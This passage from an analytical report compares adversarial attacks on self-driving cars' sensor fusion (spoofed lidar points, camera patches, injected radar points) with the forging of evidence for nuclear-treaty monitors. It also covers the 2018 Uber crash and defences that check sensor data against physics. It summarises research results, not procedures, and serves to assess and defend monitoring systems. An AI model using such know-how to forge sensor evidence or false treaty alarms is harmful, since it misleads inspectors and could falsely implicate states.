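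The attack worked much better when the false points lay on the line of sight to a real car. In one example, 20 false points about 7 m behind a car made the program report a car at the false position and miss the real one, although the real car had 238 points. The attacker needs to know roughly where the car is but doesn't need to know anything about the program. In simulations based on recorded traffic, nearly every car between 15 and 40 m away was vulnerable in all seven programs tested.

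"Vulnerable" here means that at least one of the many combinations of distance and number of points produced a false car. The figure therefore overstates how often an attacker would succeed with one attempt and a guessed combination. The researchers also used real equipment to place false points behind a parked car, but they had not fully demonstrated the attack with every vehicle moving.

A treaty monitor that matches tremors with satellite images could have the same weakness as the cars, because a sensor that is working correctly can support a forged signal. The estimated positions of small tremors, such as the two in China in June 2020, can be far off. Suppose one innocent place in every 3,000 km² shows activity that looks suspicious from orbit. A search within 30 km of a forged tremor would find at least one such place about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for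 a search within 3 km. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when both sensors can locate the event precisely.

### When one sensor dominates

Newer programs often combine the sensors earlier, merging the features that neural networks extract from each. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six such programs through the camera alone, using patches designed with full knowledge of each program. Although the laser data were genuine and the programs normally relied on them more than on the camera, a patch on a car or pedestrian lowered the program's average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156.

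These attacks were meant to hide objects. The same kind of patch reduced the score by 90 per cent in a camera-only program and by an average of 79 per cent in the fused ones, so fusion helped a little. In a partly physical test, the researchers photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and combined the photographs with laser data from a similar scene. The scores fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

Patches on the road, away from any object, affected only two of the six programs. But the researchers optimised those patches to hide nearby objects and did not try to create false ones. The other four programs might therefore still be open to creation attacks by a forger, who usually has to work on empty ground.

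Zhou and colleagues found that programs that combine a camera with a radar can depend even more unevenly on their two sensors. They tested two object detectors and three programs that estimate distance, using simulated disturbances that needed no knowledge of the programs. Strong blurring of the camera image lowered the detectors' mean average precision by about 25 per cent. Increasing the number of radar points by up to 50 per cent with false ones lowered the two detectors' scores by only 2 and 7 per cent. Adding 10 per cent raised the scores slightly.

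The detectors usually look for objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match one, so they largely ignored the false points. A false object that appears only in the radar data is therefore unlikely to be reported. But if an attacker made the camera detector report a false object, the radar data would do little to rule it out. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, nor did they design their false points to match the image, whereas Hallyburton and colleagues did design theirs to match.

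A treaty monitor could have a dominant sensor too. If analysts consult radio intercepts only after a satellite image has raised suspicion, and interpret them in light of that image, the monitor depends mostly on the satellite even though it has two sensors. Its operators could test for this by replacing each sensor's data with data from an unrelated innocent event and measuring how often the final judgement changes.

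An attacker might also forge both sensors' data. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack with an infrared laser and false lidar echoes, and report that it produced phantom objects with high confidence. Theirs is one of the few results on creating a false object across two sensors, but the test was entirely digital.

### Checking each sensor against physics

Another defence looks for physical errors in a single sensor's data. Real cars close to a laser scanner reflect many points, while an attacker can add only a limited number. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, used this difference to remove false cars in three steps:

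1. The software divides the scene into columns one metre square.
2. A small classifier judges, from the points in each column and their distance from the scanner, whether the column contains part of a real object.
3. If too few of a reported car's columns pass, the software deletes the car.

The check removed at least 70 per cent of the false cars in most tests, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30 per cent. When attackers knew about the check and designed their points to pass it, the check cut their success against one detector from about 45 per cent to between 13 and 22 per cent, depending on the version. It also made the detectors more accurate on ordinary scenes.

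Xiao and colleagues regard such checks as an addition to fusion, and in a preliminary test their check completely stopped one attack on a camera-and-laser program. Their main tests covered three attacks but not the line-of-sight attack, which places false points in line with a real car. That attack can work from tens of metres away, and the check gives less certain results for distant vehicles. The closest equivalents for treaty monitors are checks on the shadow that a real vehicle casts in a radar image and on the P/S ratio of a seismic record. Both test whether the evidence could have come from the reported object or event, whatever the classifier's score.

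### The Uber crash of 2018

Zhang and colleagues drew on an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board to examine how a system with several sensors can fail without an attacker. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a lidar, a radar and a camera was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle.

The camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before the impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it classed her as "other", it assumed she was not moving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and the investigators reported that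 this version would have prevented the collision.

The RAND team concluded that the software was not really fusing its data, because it seemed to rely on whichever sensor had reported most recently. The team also noted that two of the three sensor systems had failed to identify the woman correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A situation that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another.

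The crash involved a missed detection and nobody tampered with the sensors, so it is only indirect evidence about induced false alarms. But it shows that different kinds of sensor can make errors at the same time. If two of three sensors misread the same innocent event, a majority vote will produce a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software keep a lasting record of each object and compare every new detection with it. This would have helped in Tempe, but it does harm when the record is false. Xiao and colleagues describe a common tracking program that starts following an object after detecting it in six frames and stops only after 60 frames without a match. At 30 frames a second, someone who forges a car for a fifth of a second can make the program track it for two more seconds. An inspectorate's file on a site may have the same bias if one false alarm makes analysts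 suspicious for years, while a long run of innocent images does little to reassure them.

### Dead channels and noisy ones

Engineers often test a sensor network by switching off some of the sensors, but this does not show how the network will handle misleading data. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, published in June 2026, Isao Kurosawa tested four detectors on seismic records, fibre-optic recordings from a borehole and machine vibrations. Each record had eight channels. The table gives the probability that a detector scored a real event above a record without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

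| Detector | All channels working | 4 of 8 channels lost | 7 of 8 channels lost | Noise 1.8 times as strong as the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 |
| Small Transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
| CEPHALON, a design with many parallel parts | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 |

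The two convolutional networks coped best with lost channels and worst with noise. CEPHALON tolerated noise mostly because the software randomly switched off each channel 20 per cent of the time during training. With noise about three times as strong as the signal, it scored 0.899. The score fell to 0.603 when it was trained without the random switching, but only to 0.853 when most of its parallel parts were turned off.

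The study did not cover a third condition, in which an attacker tampers with a channel. The channel still works, and may carry a clear false signal instead of noise. Training with missing channels discourages a detector from relying on any one of them, so it might also limit what an attacker can do by forging a single channel, but that would have to be tested separately. The study also combined channels of similar data, so it does not show how a monitor would handle a conflict between, say, a seismic record and a photograph.

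### How far RAND's argument holds

The car experiments partly support RAND's argument. An attacker who forges one sensor's data without considering the others usually fails. The simple laser attack had low success rates, and false radar points had little effect. The argument is weaker against an attacker who makes the false data match something the other sensors detect, or who attacks the sensor the system depends on most.

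By 2021, researchers had designed objects that misled both a car's camera and its laser scanner, yet the 2022 RAND report also states that adversarial attacks work on only one kind of sensor at a time. Fooling an optical satellite, a radar satellite and a radio receiver together would be much harder than fooling a car's sensors, because the three detect different things at different times. The sources here contain no experiment that attempts it.

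A larger problem is that the RAND team studied attempts to hide objects rather than forge them. In their scenario, at least one of three sensors detects the hidden object, and people review the detections. A system that follows up every detection resembles the any-one rule, which is the best of the three rules against hiding and the worst against forging. RAND's case for fusion therefore carries over to false alarms only if the other sensors can overrule the one that raised the alarm. A treaty body that allows this will miss some real violations.

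Treaty monitors should have advantages over self-driving cars. A car has to combine its sensor data in a fraction of a second, often inside one neural network, so a disturbance in one sensor can affect the whole calculation. Inspectors can keep each sensor's result separate, wait for another satellite pass and investigate why one sensor detected nothing. These advantages are greatest when the sensors' operators do not share software, data or premises.

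### Which agreements have several kinds of evidence

How much fusion can help depends on what the violation would leave behind. The table sets out the main cases for the nuclear agreements.

| What the monitor is looking for | Sensors that could record it | What remains in difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test in the air | Infrasound and radionuclide stations, satellites | Usually several kinds |
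| Nuclear test under water | Hydroacoustic, seismic and radionuclide stations | Usually several kinds |
| Nuclear test underground | Seismic stations, satellites, and radionuclide stations if gas escapes | Seismic records, sometimes from very few stations |
| Diversion of material at a declared plant | Cameras, scales, flow meters, inspectors' own measurements | Several kinds, all on the operator's premises |
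| Undeclared nuclear work at a closed site | Optical and radar satellites, intelligence tips | Mostly satellite images |
| More missiles or launchers than a treaty allows | Satellites, and on-site inspections where the treaty provides for them | Satellite images and other intelligence |

The test-ban network looks like the best example of fusion because it combines four kinds of sensor, though they rarely all record the same event. A tremor on land may not appear in the hydroacoustic data, and a well-sealed underground blast may release no detectable gas. The evidence for the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 consisted of weak seismic signals.

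A declared plant has many kinds of instrument, but one operator has access to most of them, so a single person might be able to change the scale and flow meter readings together. Inspectors can reduce their dependence on the operator by using authenticated instruments and weighing the material themselves. They cannot do this at a closed site, where a second satellite with a different kind of sensor may be the only check.

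A second kind of sensor is also of limited use if it often misses real violations. Suppose that seismic stations detect 90 per cent of underground tests, but radioactive gas escapes and reaches a station after only 30 per cent of them. A rule that required both signals would catch only 27 per cent of tests, so governments would probably reject it. If analysts do not require the gas, its absence does little to clear a falsely accused state. If the gas detectors have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, finding no gas lowers the odds that a test took place by only about 30 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a sensor that detected 90 per cent of tests.
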